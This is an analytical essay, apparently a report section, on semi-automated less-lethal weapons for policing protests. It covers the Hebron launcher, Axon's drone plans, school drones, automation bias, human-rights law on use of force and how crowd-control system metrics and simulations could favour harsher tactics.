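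Israel says the technology saves lives on both sides. This is plausible because soldiers in the West Bank also carry live ammunition, and a soldier at a safe distance has less reason to fear a crowd and shoot. But the army does not appear to have published figures to test the claim with. Little is known about the launchers' later use, how many people they have injured, or whether the army made the trial permanent. Issa Amro, a human rights activist in Hebron, objected that hundreds of people pass the roadblock, so any failure could affect many of them.

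### Axon's drone and its ethics board

Axon's Taser fires barbed probes that deliver an electric shock, making a person's muscles contract. In 2021, the company told its AI Ethics Board, a group of outside advisers, that it planned a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) reports that several members thought using it for crowd control at protests was too inappropriate to discuss further. The board considered only one use, against an armed person when police would otherwise have to use a gun. An ordinary Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so an officer using one has to be dangerously close to the armed person.

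The board spent a year designing safeguards for a pilot, then voted eight to four against running it. The four in favour thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that police would follow them. There are about 18,000 police agencies in the United States, some badly run, and officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another.

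The board also looked at whether ordinary Tasers reduce violence. A study of Chicago police found that use of force rose by 10% after officers got Tasers and that gun use did not fall. Use of force later decreased after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Taser-equipped colleagues. More aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first, so the weapon may not explain the whole increase.

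Axon announced a different plan less than three weeks after the vote, and nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon (2022) proposed putting drones in schools and other buildings to incapacitate a gunman in under a minute. Software would help the operator aim, but a trained person would make every decision to use force and accept legal and moral responsibility for it.

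Nine of the twelve board members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and that the plan relied on constant camera surveillance. They also thought the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. Friedman and colleagues add that gunmen often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and that drones can't get through closed doors.

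Axon then paused the programme. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, acknowledged that the company's passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly", according to Police Magazine. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon was still exploring the idea a year later. Axon estimated that police could have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share the analysis when asked.

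### Pepper-spray drones in schools

Another company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, has since put armed drones in schools. Its small plastic drones can flash strobe lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram a person at 60 miles an hour. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reported in July that at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado would have them. The first was Deltona High School in Florida, which planned to install 39, according to Blad (2026).

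After a teacher raises the alarm with a phone app or panic button, pilots in Austin fly the drones through the corridors. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. Its founder, Justin Marston, said the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a student pulled a knife. As of July, nobody had used them in a real shooting.

Florida will review violent incidents and response times at the three schools and ask people whether they feel safer. This is unlikely to show whether the drones can stop a gunman, because shootings are rare and the schools will probably not have one. Response times and feelings of safety are proxies, and a drone could improve both yet fail against someone with a rifle.

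Axon has meanwhile moved further into ordinary police drones. In 2023, it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of indoor drones. According to DroneLife (2025), these drones have optional strobe lights for disorienting people. In November 2026, Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in Skydio, whose drones Los Angeles police fly over protests. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reports that Axon will become Skydio's only distributor to public-safety agencies in the United States and Canada.

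Neither company appears to have announced that it will arm those drones for police. But when asked about the military on a podcast in 2026, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said it was "ultimately misguided" for a company to ban customers from particular uses. EFF argues that his answer matters for police too, because company policy currently does more than law to keep weapons off police drones in the United States.

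### Who does what in a use of force

A use of force has several stages, and "a human decides" can refer to any of them. The table lists seven stages and shows who does each one in the three systems. Entries marked "probably" are guesses.

| Stage | Hebron launcher | Axon's 2022 proposal | School drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is wrong | Probably a soldier | People and AI watching cameras, or someone pressing a panic button | A teacher or other member of staff |
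| Classify it as a threat | Probably a soldier | People and AI | Probably the pilots and their operations centre |
| Select a person | A soldier or the software | Probably the operator | Probably the pilot |
| Aim | Software, at least in part | The operator, with software's help | The pilot |
| Authorise force | Probably a soldier | The operator | Probably the pilot |
| Release the weapon | A soldier, perhaps with software timing the shot | The operator | The pilot |
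| Stop | Probably a soldier | Probably the operator | Probably the pilot |

As described, none of the three is autonomous, because a person still decides whether to use force. The Hebron launcher comes closest if its software marks the targets, since the soldier might then do no more than approve them.

Authorising a shot and firing it are usually a single act, but they can be separated. Axon's former board wanted a lock that would stop an officer from firing until a supervisor had confirmed that the shot was within the rules. The board also ruled out standing instructions such as "fire at anyone holding a gun", because the person who gives one decides only once and leaves every later decision to the machine.

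The operator needs a way to call off the drone in the second or two before it hits someone, because an attacker may drop the weapon or the operator may notice that the target is a plain-clothes officer. This need is easy to overlook because stopping seems to require no decision.

### How much an approver decides

Suppose someone in a crowd of a thousand throws a stone. Software controlling a launcher above the square draws a box around a young man with his arm raised and prompts an operator to approve or reject firing a sponge round at him. The software has already selected the man and narrowed the decision to whether to shoot him. The operator may never consider that the woman next to him threw the stone, or that an officer could go and talk to them both.

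Operators may also have very little time to decide. The Markup describes a scene from Smith's 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, in which software detects gunshots at a daycare centre, releases a drone and locates the muzzle flash. Police then fire the drone's Taser remotely. All of this happens within two seconds of the gunfire, which is long enough for a person to press a button but hardly long enough to check whether the software is right.

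Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students do a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, those students responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for students without a computer. They also often followed the computer's wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

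A more recent experiment is closer to a decision about force. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The images were hard to judge, which made accepting advice more reasonable, and no real lives were at stake, but many participants still let random advice overturn a decision they had already made.

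Experience with AI may help people avoid over-relying on it, but perhaps only when they have a lot. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make an operator more trusting without making them much better at spotting errors.

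Police officers don't simply obey software, though. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock predictive-policing system on Dutch officers, who tended to follow its advice when it matched their own judgement. Explaining the advice made no difference to their trust. This tendency helps if the software makes a mistake that an officer would not, but it is a problem if the software flags people whom officers already expect to cause trouble, as Belgian gendarmes expected England fans to in 2000.

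The detector in the earlier example flagged 68 people in the square, only 19 of whom had thrown stones. If an operator approved all 19 and two-thirds of the 49 people flagged by mistake, there would be about 52 approved targets, 33 of them peaceful. The human check would raise the share of correct targets only from 28% to 37%.

Axon's former board wanted operators at the scene and, where it was safe, able to see both the drone and the suspect, so that they had their own view of events. Pilots in Austin can't do that when they fly a drone at a school in Florida. Another safeguard would be to have the operator choose the target and limit the software to aiming. There are practical reasons for this human control, whatever the law requires.

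### From one gunman to a protest

Axon's proposed drone and the school drones are meant for use against a lone attacker, not crowds. A police force that already owned such drones might still want to use them at a protest, where much of the reasoning behind them would no longer hold.

A gunman in a school is relatively easy to define as a target, because gunshots and muzzle flashes point to one person. Even so, the school-safety consultant Curtis Lavarello told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a remote pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the shooter. The signs are much weaker at a protest, where a raised arm may belong to someone throwing a stone, waving or holding up a phone, and the person who threw the last stone may have stepped back into the crowd.

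The threat is also different. Marston says most of the shooting in an attack happens in the first 120 seconds, so waiting can lead to many deaths, and a high risk of hurting the wrong person may be worth taking. Stones thrown at a protest can kill too, but officers behind shields can usually step back, call for help or talk. If someone at a protest did start shooting, the argument for taking that risk would apply, but only to that person and only until the shooting stopped.

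The third difference is the risk to bystanders. A school corridor may be crowded too, but in a packed square someone is almost always directly behind or beside the target. A person who collapses from a Taser shock could be trampled, and a drone that misses at 60 miles an hour will probably hit someone else. Friedman and colleagues also warn that armed drones could make a crowd panic, which might injure or kill people even if no drone fired.

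The case for replacing guns is also weaker, because police would not normally shoot a protester for throwing a bottle. It is stronger in the West Bank, where soldiers sometimes fire live rounds at protesters.

Makers reply that precise aim spares bystanders. For single projectiles, this is a good argument. Officers are often tired, frightened and aiming at someone who is moving, and a computer that tracks the target could reduce misses. Fewer bystanders would then be bruised or lose an eye, and the social identity model implies that the rest of the crowd would have less reason to turn against the police.

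Better aim has physical limits, though. If a sponge round averages 70 metres a second, it takes over half a second to travel 40 metres. Software can allow for that delay if a runner keeps going straight, but not if the runner suddenly turns. Good aim matters much less with tear gas, which the Hebron launcher can also fire.

Above all, precise aim doesn't help if the software or the operator has chosen the wrong person.

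## What the law allows police to delegate to a machine

Who gets hit also matters in law, because when police injure people, human rights courts judge the force separately for each person and for the moment when police used it. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons at protests, so what police may delegate to software depends on general rules about force, a few UN documents that mention such weapons, and national laws mostly written for other problems.

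### The tests for police force

The main international rules are the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress adopted in 1990. They are not a treaty, but many governments and courts accept them as an authoritative statement of the law. Heyns (2014), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, explains the tests that follow from them. (Christof Heyns was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings.) The main ones are:

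- Legality: a published law that meets international standards must allow the force.
- Necessity: force must be a last resort, and police must use no more than they need.
- Proportionality: the harm must not outweigh what the force protects.
- Precaution: police must plan ahead to avoid needing force and to limit the damage if they do.
- Accountability: the state must investigate injuries and deaths, and whoever broke the rules must answer for it.

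Heyns compares necessity to a ladder that police may climb only as far as they have to, and proportionality to a limit on how high they may go at all. Suppose twenty people in a crowd of a thousand are spray-painting a bank, and only tear gas would stop them. Gas might then be necessary, but it would still be disproportionate, because paint on a wall doesn't justify gassing the whole crowd.

The threat must also be immediate, which for Heyns means "a matter of seconds, not hours". A man who threw a stone a minute ago and is now walking away with empty hands no longer poses an immediate threat. Police may still arrest him, but they may not shoot him with a rubber bullet for having thrown it. Software that kept labelling him a stone-thrower would wrongly class him as a threat, so any such label should expire within seconds.

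The tests apply to each person separately because other people's conduct can't remove a protester's rights. Heyns notes that a few violent protesters do not make a whole demonstration violent. In the square, the 980 people who have thrown nothing keep their right to assemble.

The duty of precaution covers decisions made long before the event. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), soldiers had killed people they wrongly but honestly believed were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights found that the soldiers' honest mistake did not itself violate the right to life, but that the poor control and organisation of the operation did. An armed drone's specification would be part of how an operation is organised, so a police department could be at fault for something it wrote months earlier, even if the operator acted honestly.

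Programmers could follow national law exactly and still produce a system that fails the international tests. Heyns reviewed legislation from 146 countries and found that some laws let police use force simply because a crowd has ignored an order to disperse. One allowed lethal weapons against demonstrators who tried to pass a police barrier. Heyns traces many of these laws to colonial models. India's code of criminal procedure still has a dispersal rule of this kind, which may help explain why Haryana's reported drone sequence depends so much on whether people leave.

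### Rubber bullets in Tbilisi

The most detailed recent ruling on force at protests is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsaava and Others v. Georgia* (2025). On 20 June 2019, a member of the Russian parliament gave a speech in Russian from the Speaker's chair of the Georgian parliament. About 12,000 people gathered outside in protest. Most were peaceful, but between 300 and 1,000 tried to break through the police line. Police fired tear gas just before midnight and rubber bullets soon afterwards.

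Police fired about 800 rubber bullets over three to four hours. The European Court of Human Rights' press release *Unjustified use of force and rubber bullets in dispersal of protest* (2025) reports that more than 200 people were injured, including about 80 police officers and 40 journalists. Some of the 26 people who brought the case had lost an eye or their sight.

In May 2024, a smaller panel of judges found only that Georgia had failed to investigate properly. On 11 December 2025, the Grand Chamber, whose judgments are final, went further and found inhuman or degrading treatment of 24 applicants, 20 of them hit by rubber bullets. It accepted that individual officers might have been justified in firing at violent demonstrators, and that police arguably had good reason to clear the area around parliament. But it asked whether force had been necessary against each applicant, and it rejected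 the government's "broad-brush explanations", which were mainly that the demonstration as a whole was violent.

The government had to justify each injury because it held most of the evidence about what police did and why. This would be a serious problem for a force using a learned system. To defend a shot that blinded someone, the force would need to show what that person was doing, and proof that the software was usually right would not be enough.

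The European Court of Human Rights also listed six minimum rules that national law must contain before police fire kinetic impact projectiles at a demonstration. None of them mentions software, but each would affect a specification:

| National law must require | What this would mean for an automated launcher |
|---|---|
| Use only as a last resort against a real and imminent threat to life or limb | A blocked road or a head count can't be the trigger |
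| Targeted fire, not general crowd control | The target must be a particular person, not an area |
| No multiple or metal projectiles | The permitted actions must exclude them |
| A warning, unless clearly unfeasible | A log that a recording played may not prove that anyone heard it |
| Use only by officers trained in the weapon and its risks | It is unclear who the officer is if software fires |
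| A strict chain of command, as far as possible | A commander's refusal must stop the weapon |

The rule about trained officers may be the biggest obstacle to autonomous fire. Read literally, it excludes machines because they aren't officers. A government could reply that whoever switched the system on was the officer using it. The court did not consider such a case, so the question is open, but that reply is hard to reconcile with the requirement that police justify each shot separately.

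The rule about command could favour some automation. Radio recordings from Tbilisi show the interior minister and his deputies ruling out rubber bullets. At 2:34 a.m., the head of the special unit asked for permission to use them and was refused, but his officers went on firing. An electronic lock controlled by the commander would have stopped them without letting software decide whom to shoot.

The case also shows the risk of copying rules straight into code. Georgian regulations generally required officers to fire from at least 20 metres away, but one type of round that police used was accurate only up to about 5 metres, according to the investigation. A launcher programmed to keep the legal distance would have regularly missed its target with these rounds.

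The six rules cover projectiles, not tear gas. For other weapons, including gas, the court requires national rules suited to each weapon and its dangers, and a general duty to act proportionately is not enough. Albania belongs to the same human rights system, so this requirement applies to the gas drones in Tirana. The ombudsman there has asked police about similar issues.

Georgia's justice ministry emphasised a different part of the judgment. According to InterPressNews' *Ministry of Justice on the events of June 20* (2025), it said the court had confirmed the state's right to use such weapons when people attack officers or try to storm state institutions. The judgment does not rule out force against attackers, but it faulted a Georgian law that let police fire rubber bullets to protect a building, because only a threat to life or limb can justify them.

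### What UN documents say about machines

The Basic Principles do not mention autonomous weapons, but they encourage governments to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" so that police have alternatives to guns. Heyns finds this encouragement unsurprising, since little was known in 1990 about the risks of such weapons, but thinks it now reads too much like an unqualified endorsement.

The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020), as quoted by the European Court of Human Rights, requires police to direct individually aimed weapons only at people engaged in violence. It allows police to use tear gas against violent groups, or against a whole assembly when dispersing it is lawful. Even then, police should normally give a warning, allow time to obey it and make sure people have a safe way out.

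According to the guidance, firing projectiles "from the air or from an elevated position" makes them more likely to hit people's heads. This applies to drones and to launchers mounted above a street, whether a person or a computer aims them. Under the guidance, a projectile should also land within a circle 10 centimetres wide around the point of aim.

The clearest ban on autonomous weapons at protests is in General Comment 37 (2020) from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights. Under the comment, police "must never" use fully autonomous systems at an assembly if these can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, 2025).

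The more natural reading of the ban seems to be that it doesn't cover a drone that drops tear gas, because it is worded for lethal force and the law usually treats tear gas and firearms separately. But the ban covers systems with which lethal force "can be used", and gas canisters have killed people by hitting them on the head, so it could also be read to include such drones. The passage does not ban remote-controlled weapons, provided a person really decides whether to use force.

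In 2016, Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, had proposed a broader rule. Human Rights Watch quotes them as writing that officials must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". This covers gas and rubber bullets too, but it carries less weight than a general comment because it is a recommendation by two individuals. It also concerns only the last stages of a use of force, so a police force could comply by having someone press the button after software had chosen the target.

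Such cases are usually said to lack "meaningful human control". Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) notes that the term has no agreed legal definition. Human Rights Watch proposes several elements, such as an operator who understands how the system works and can intervene, and limits on where and for how long it operates. An operator with two seconds to approve a target would struggle to meet that standard.

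### The argument against delegation

Heyns raised the alarm about autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Human Rights Watch have since developed the case in detail, for both war and policing. Applied to protests, it runs roughly like this:

1. Police may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate against this person at this moment.
2. Judging that takes an understanding of people and situations that machines lack.
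3. Respect for human dignity requires a person to make the decision, even if a machine would get it right.
4. When an autonomous system injures someone unlawfully, the law has difficulty holding anyone responsible.
5. Police should therefore not let machines decide to use force.

The arguments from judgement, dignity and responsibility are independent of each other. Someone who thinks machines will soon judge as well as people may still object that nobody would answer for the machines' mistakes.

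### Can a machine judge necessity?

Apparent signs of violence at a protest can be misleading. Peaceful people wear helmets, gas masks and hoods, carry mock weapons, and push and shove. A person throwing a punch may be defending himself against someone who attacked him a moment earlier. Human Rights Watch argues that interpreting these signs requires knowing the protest's history, sensing the mood of the crowd and reading small gestures. It doubts that anyone could program or train a system for every situation.

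They also point out that errors may affect some people more than others. In one test they describe, an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it expected wheelchairs to move forwards, and giving it more data only made it more certain. People may also behave differently in front of a machine, which could mistake their fear for a threat.

Amnesty International extends the argument to less-lethal weapons. Under the Basic Principles, police should try non-violent means first and train officers in negotiation, persuasion and crowd behaviour. Amnesty International considers these inherently human skills that cannot be automated. On this view, a system carrying only gas would fail the necessity test because it could not try non-violent means first.

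Supporters of automation can reply that sensors and software keep improving, which is a good reply to many of the examples. A better camera can distinguish an umbrella from a stick, and engineers can test a system with wheelchair users before selling it. The claim about negotiation is also less convincing now that AI systems can hold long, persuasive conversations. A drone could at least explain an order and answer questions, although noise would still be a problem. Human Rights Watch mostly writes that success seems "unlikely", not impossible.

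Better sensors solve only part of the problem, because necessity also depends on what would happen if police did something milder, such as waiting five minutes or opening a street. Police records are a poor basis for predicting this.

The argument from judgement is a good reason not to delegate force for now, but it depends on evidence that could change. Amnesty International seems right to suggest that a government that wants such a weapon should first show that each intended use would be lawful.

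### Does dignity require a human decision?

Human Rights Watch says that letting machines decide to kill would violate human dignity even if they made no errors, because of how the decision is made. On this view, whoever takes a life must understand what it is worth, but a machine can't understand this and treats its targets as data points.

This argument is most convincing for killing, the case Human Rights Watch mainly discusses. It is less clear that someone bruised by a rubber bullet suffers an additional wrong because software, rather than an officer, chose to fire it. Human decisions can also be impersonal, as when an officer fires gas into a crowd of a thousand without considering each person individually, or an operator approves every alert while barely considering the people affected.

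The dignity argument still has some force for less-lethal weapons. A protester who meets an officer can explain, plead or show that her hands are empty, and the officer can decide to let her go. She loses that chance if a machine acts without taking account of what she says or does. The same objection applies to gas from a remote-controlled drone, because the pilot can't hear her either. If dignity requires that kind of contact, having a human operator isn't enough to provide it.

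Human Rights Watch also argues that fear might keep people away from protests if they knew that armed machines could be overhead, even if the machines never fired. This seems plausible, although gas drones with human pilots might frighten people just as much.

### Who answers for the mistake?

Commanders normally answer for their officers' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Human Rights Watch argues that this rule works badly for autonomous systems, because the operator may be unable to predict what the system will do and nobody can punish a machine. Suing the maker may not work either, since American law protects government contractors from many such claims.

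One reply is that machines keep better records. In Tbilisi, where such records were missing, more than five and a half years of investigation had not established who shot the applicants or who gave the orders. The officers wore no identifying insignia. Prosecutors named three officers as suspects, but none of them had injured the applicants, and all three received an amnesty. A launcher that logged every shot, with video and the operator's name, would have left investigators far fewer excuses for not identifying who fired.

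Records show what happened, but not who is to blame. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the state must try to identify and punish those responsible, not just pay compensation. It has also required investigators to examine how police planned and controlled the operation. For an autonomous system, that inquiry would extend to the commander who deployed it, the officials who approved its specification and perhaps the engineers who tested it.

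Each of these people could blame another. A law could reduce the problem by requiring one named official to accept responsibility before each deployment, including for errors that nobody specifically foresaw. It would be fairly easy to justify disciplining or suing that official, but not imprisoning them for an unforeseeable error, so part of the problem would remain.

### What if officers make more mistakes?

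Tired and frightened officers hit the wrong people too. Suppose that 10% of the rubber bullets officers fire hit someone who posed no threat, compared with 2% of those fired by software. Over 800 rounds, officers would hit 80 such people and the software would hit 16, so refusing to use the software would mean 64 more wrongful injuries.

This is the best argument for delegation, but it depends on error rates for officers and software firing at real protests, and nobody has published either. The advantage would also disappear if automation made firing so easy that police fired five times as often.

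Human Rights Watch replies that people, unlike machines, can uphold the rights of others and accept the consequences when they fail. That supports the arguments about dignity and responsibility, but it doesn't address the injuries to the 64 people. If good evidence of such a difference ever appeared, opponents would have to explain why those injuries were worth accepting.

Each of the 16 people hit by the software could still bring a claim, and the government could not defend itself by citing the software's average performance. When an officer makes a mistake, courts may accept that he honestly believed someone's life was in danger. Software has no such beliefs, so a court would probably look instead at whether the people who built, tested and deployed it had taken enough care.

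### American law

The US Constitution sets a looser standard, under which force does not have to be the last resort. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that force during an arrest or other seizure must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. Judges consider how serious the suspected crime was and whether the person posed an immediate threat, was resisting or was fleeing.

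The reasonable-officer test is hard to apply to machines because it is based on a person in danger who has to decide in a split second. A drone pilot several miles away is in no danger, and software is not an officer. Courts could ask what an officer at the scene would have done, or they could expect more patience from someone who is safe. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider the events leading up to the use of force, not just the moment of threat. Those events might include the decision to send an armed drone.

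State laws vary widely. North Dakota's 2015 drone law began as a bill to ban all weapons on police drones. After lobbying by a police association, legislators narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, so it doesn't cover Tasers, tear gas or rubber bullets. The law limits which weapons a drone may carry but doesn't require a human to decide whether to use the permitted ones.

Virginia bars state and local agencies from deploying weaponised drones, with narrow exceptions, and Illinois banned both lethal and non-lethal weapons on police drones in 2023. Anyone can check compliance by looking at the aircraft, but the rules don't cover a launcher on a wall, such as the one in Hebron.

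California regulates the force used at protests rather than the machines that might deliver it. A 2021 law restricts the use of projectiles and chemical agents to disperse a crowd. Police must first try other methods where reasonable, give repeated audible warnings and allow time to leave. They must also try to distinguish violent people from others, and may not fire indiscriminately into a crowd or aim at the head. Breaking a curfew or disobeying a police order does not by itself justify these weapons. Haryana's reported sequence, in which people who stay may eventually face gas, would therefore probably be illegal in California unless something more dangerous was happening.

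The California law does not mention autonomous weapons, but it comes close to banning their use of tear gas. Only a commanding officer at the scene may authorise tear gas at a protest, so neither software nor a commander watching remotely could give permission. But the law lets police use tear gas to bring a dangerous and unlawful situation under control, which is a broader standard than protecting people from death or serious injury, and it does not bind federal agents.

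### The EU's AI Act and the UN talks

The European Union's AI Act covers police software, though it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and tightly restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. It contains no rule on when a machine may use force.

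The Act imposes heavier duties, including logging and human oversight, on systems it lists as high-risk. The list includes some police uses, such as identifying people by their faces or assessing how likely someone is to offend. A drone that counted the people left in a square and released gas if the count exceeded a set number would do neither, so those duties might not apply to it. They would more plausibly apply to software that picked out individuals as violent, though its maker could argue that it detects current behavior rather than predicting crimes.

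Since 2014, governments have held UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms used in war. Their expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. As Amnesty International points out, the convention's first article excludes "riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence". When governments extended the treaty to civil wars in 2001, they chose not to include such disturbances. A new agreement under the convention would therefore not cover protest policing unless governments changed the convention's scope.

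War and policing overlap in practice. Soldiers often do police work, and police forces acquire equipment designed for armies. The army's launcher in Hebron, for example, is a military system used to disperse crowds. Human rights law applies in both settings, but a treaty limited to war would not stop a police force from buying a similar weapon.

Human Rights Watch want a separate treaty that covers both war and policing and bans autonomous weapons that target people. They count at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Many governments have treated the subject as purely military, so this support does not amount to agreement on policing.

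## Which policing model a crowd-control system would encode

The law rules out some ways of handling a crowd but leaves police to choose among many others. With twenty people throwing stones in a square of a thousand, a system could lawfully wait, film, talk to people or ask officers to make an arrest, and its specification has to rank these options. A fairly simple argument suggests that if nobody thinks hard about the ranking, it will favour the harsher models of protest policing:

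1. An automated system works towards whatever its designers measure.
2. It is easier to measure whether a crowd has left, how many people police arrested and whether officers got hurt than whether protesters could use their rights or saw the police as legitimate.
3. A specification that nobody has examined will therefore lean towards escalated force or strategic incapacitation.

### How good is the argument?

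The claim that systems work towards what designers measure is most accurate for software trained to score well on an objective. If the score is the number of people left in the square, nothing in the training protects the rest of the protest. A hand-written rule such as "alert the commander after ten thrown objects in a minute" doesn't optimise anything. But somebody has to choose the number ten, and the department will probably adjust it later based on whichever results it records, so measurement still influences the rule, though more slowly and weakly.

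Surveys can measure what protesters think of the police. Researchers asked England fans for their views of the police before and after the 2004 European Championship, and a city could ask protesters the same questions. Some aspects of protest rights are even easier to record, such as how long the rally lasted, whether the march reached its destination and how many peaceful people had to leave. A specification could include all of these, so omitting them would be an oversight rather than a technical limit.

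A city can judge its system by legitimacy after an event, but can't easily use it to guide the system during one. Some crowd simulations do track legitimacy. WRENCH, built at the Naval Postgraduate School, an American military university, can report how a crowd's beliefs about the security forces' legitimacy change during a run. But programmers gave the simulated people those beliefs, and a camera can't read real people's beliefs from their faces. Surveys can measure those beliefs, but they take days, and a drone may have only seconds to act.

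The weakest step in the argument is from the measurements to the harsh models. A system that counted injured officers over a whole evening might find that talking kept more officers safe than force did. A department could also treat arrests as undesirable, as they are under negotiated management. The conclusion follows only if the department makes one of two easy but avoidable mistakes: treating dispersal and arrests as successes, or measuring results so soon after each action that the crowd hasn't yet reacted.

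Police also face pressure from judges and others who assess them by different measures. In Columbus, Ohio, police adopted a model based on dialogue after the unrest of 2020 and a federal court order restricting their use of force, according to Hassan and Stott (2025). This is a good objection to any claim that police technology must become harsher. It is a weaker objection to a claim about what happens by default, because a court order makes a department examine what it is doing.

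The systems in use only partly support the argument. Haryana's reported drone sequence depends mainly on whether people leave, and the Paris loudspeaker message reportedly depended on the official end of the march. But the French list of events for video software to detect included signs of a crush, and detecting those can help protect a crowd. Most departments haven't published their specifications, so the conclusion is a reasonable expectation supported by a few cases, not an established pattern.

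### Gas or talking: an example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical crowd of 1,000 people in a square, 20 are violent and 980 are peaceful. The system can either release gas or have officers talk to people and hold back.

Gas makes half of each group leave, so 10 violent and 490 peaceful people remain. Some of those who remain are now angry with the police, and 10% of the 490, or 49 people, join the violence, bringing the number of violent people to 59.

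Talking persuades a quarter of the 20 to stop, which leaves 15. Meanwhile 1% of the 980 peaceful people join in, or 9.8 on average. The total is about 25.

| What the system counts | Gas | Talking | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People left in the square | 500 | 1,000 | Gas |
| Violent people before the crowd reacts | 10 | 15 | Gas |
| Violent people after the crowd reacts | 59 | About 25 | Talking |

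The crowd and the effects of each action are the same in every row, and only the measurement changes. A department that wanted less violence and measured it honestly one minute after each action would end up with a system that chose gas.

Measuring later doesn't guarantee that talking gets the better score. If *j* is the share of the remaining peaceful people who join in after the gas, the number of violent people is 10 + 490*j*. This is lower than the total for talking whenever *j* is below about 3%, so gas still scores better if fourteen people join in, but worse if fifteen do.

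Gas would also do better under other changes to the numbers. If it cleared 90% of each group, only 2 violent and 98 peaceful people would remain, and even if 10% of the 98 joined the violence, the total would be about 12 violent people. If talking persuaded nobody to stop throwing stones, and 5% of the peaceful people joined in because the police seemed to be allowing it, talking would end with 69 violent people, ten more than the original estimate for gas.

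Research on escalation gives some reason to expect that gassing a whole crowd will draw more people into violence, but it doesn't provide a value of *j* for a particular square. Counting the violent people in the square leaves out anyone the gas injures and the 490 peaceful people whose protest it ended. It also leaves out people who carry on fighting in the next street, as some protesters in Tirana did after moving to the city hall.

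### Simulated crowds

Engineers could look for the missing number by simulating a crowd and trying each action on it thousands of times. Nobody would get hurt, and the engineers could train or test a controller there before police flew it over a real square. But every simulated crowd depends on assumptions about why people turn violent, and these can determine the result before the simulation runs.

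*ACSEE* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2019) simulates police, activists and civilians, partly to help train officers and to guide decisions about violent crowds. Everyone in the simulation has an emotion score between −1 and 1. Police have positive emotions and spread them to people nearby, while activists spread negative ones. Civilians only absorb the emotions around them, and a civilian whose score falls far enough becomes an activist. Under these rules, an officer hitting someone who was walking away cannot turn a civilian against the police.

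In one experiment with 50 activists, the simulated police subdued all of them once there were 60 officers. Adding more officers ended the violence sooner and protected more civilians, so a controller trained on this crowd would learn to send more police. Li and colleagues compared their results with videos of real events, and people in a user study found the simulated behaviour similar to real scenes. This is some evidence that the simulated crowds move realistically, but neither comparison tests whether police conduct causes violence.

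An earlier model by Joshua Epstein has a similar bias. Its simulated people become active according to their grievances, their fear of risk and the ratio of police to active people around them. *Practicality of Agent-Based Modeling of Civil Violence* (2015) objects that inputs such as "hardship" and "legitimacy" are proxies for complicated social processes, and that the model doesn't accurately reflect how riots form. The paper still considers the model useful for describing patterns of outbursts, a more modest task than choosing what police should do.

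The mathematical part of *An analysis of protesting activity and trauma through mathematical and statistical models* starts from nearly the opposite assumption. Its crowd consists of agitators, who may commit acts of aggression, and moderates, who don't. Once social tension is high enough, moderates become agitators at a rate that depends on how unfair the police seem:

unfairness = *v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + 1)

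Here *v*₁ is the number of aggressive acts by protesters and *v*₂ is the number by police, including arrests. If police have arrested nine people and protesters have committed no aggressive acts, unfairness is 0.9. If protesters have thrown ninety bottles, the same nine arrests give an unfairness of 0.09.

The researchers represent escalated force as a low threshold for responding to the crowd's aggression, and negotiated management as a high one. In a simulated crowd of 500 moderates, there is no violence if the police do nothing aggressive, but a single arrest at the start leads to a sharp rise in agitators. The researchers conclude that negotiated management is better for any crowd. That conclusion is hard to avoid because moderates in the model turn into agitators only after police aggression.

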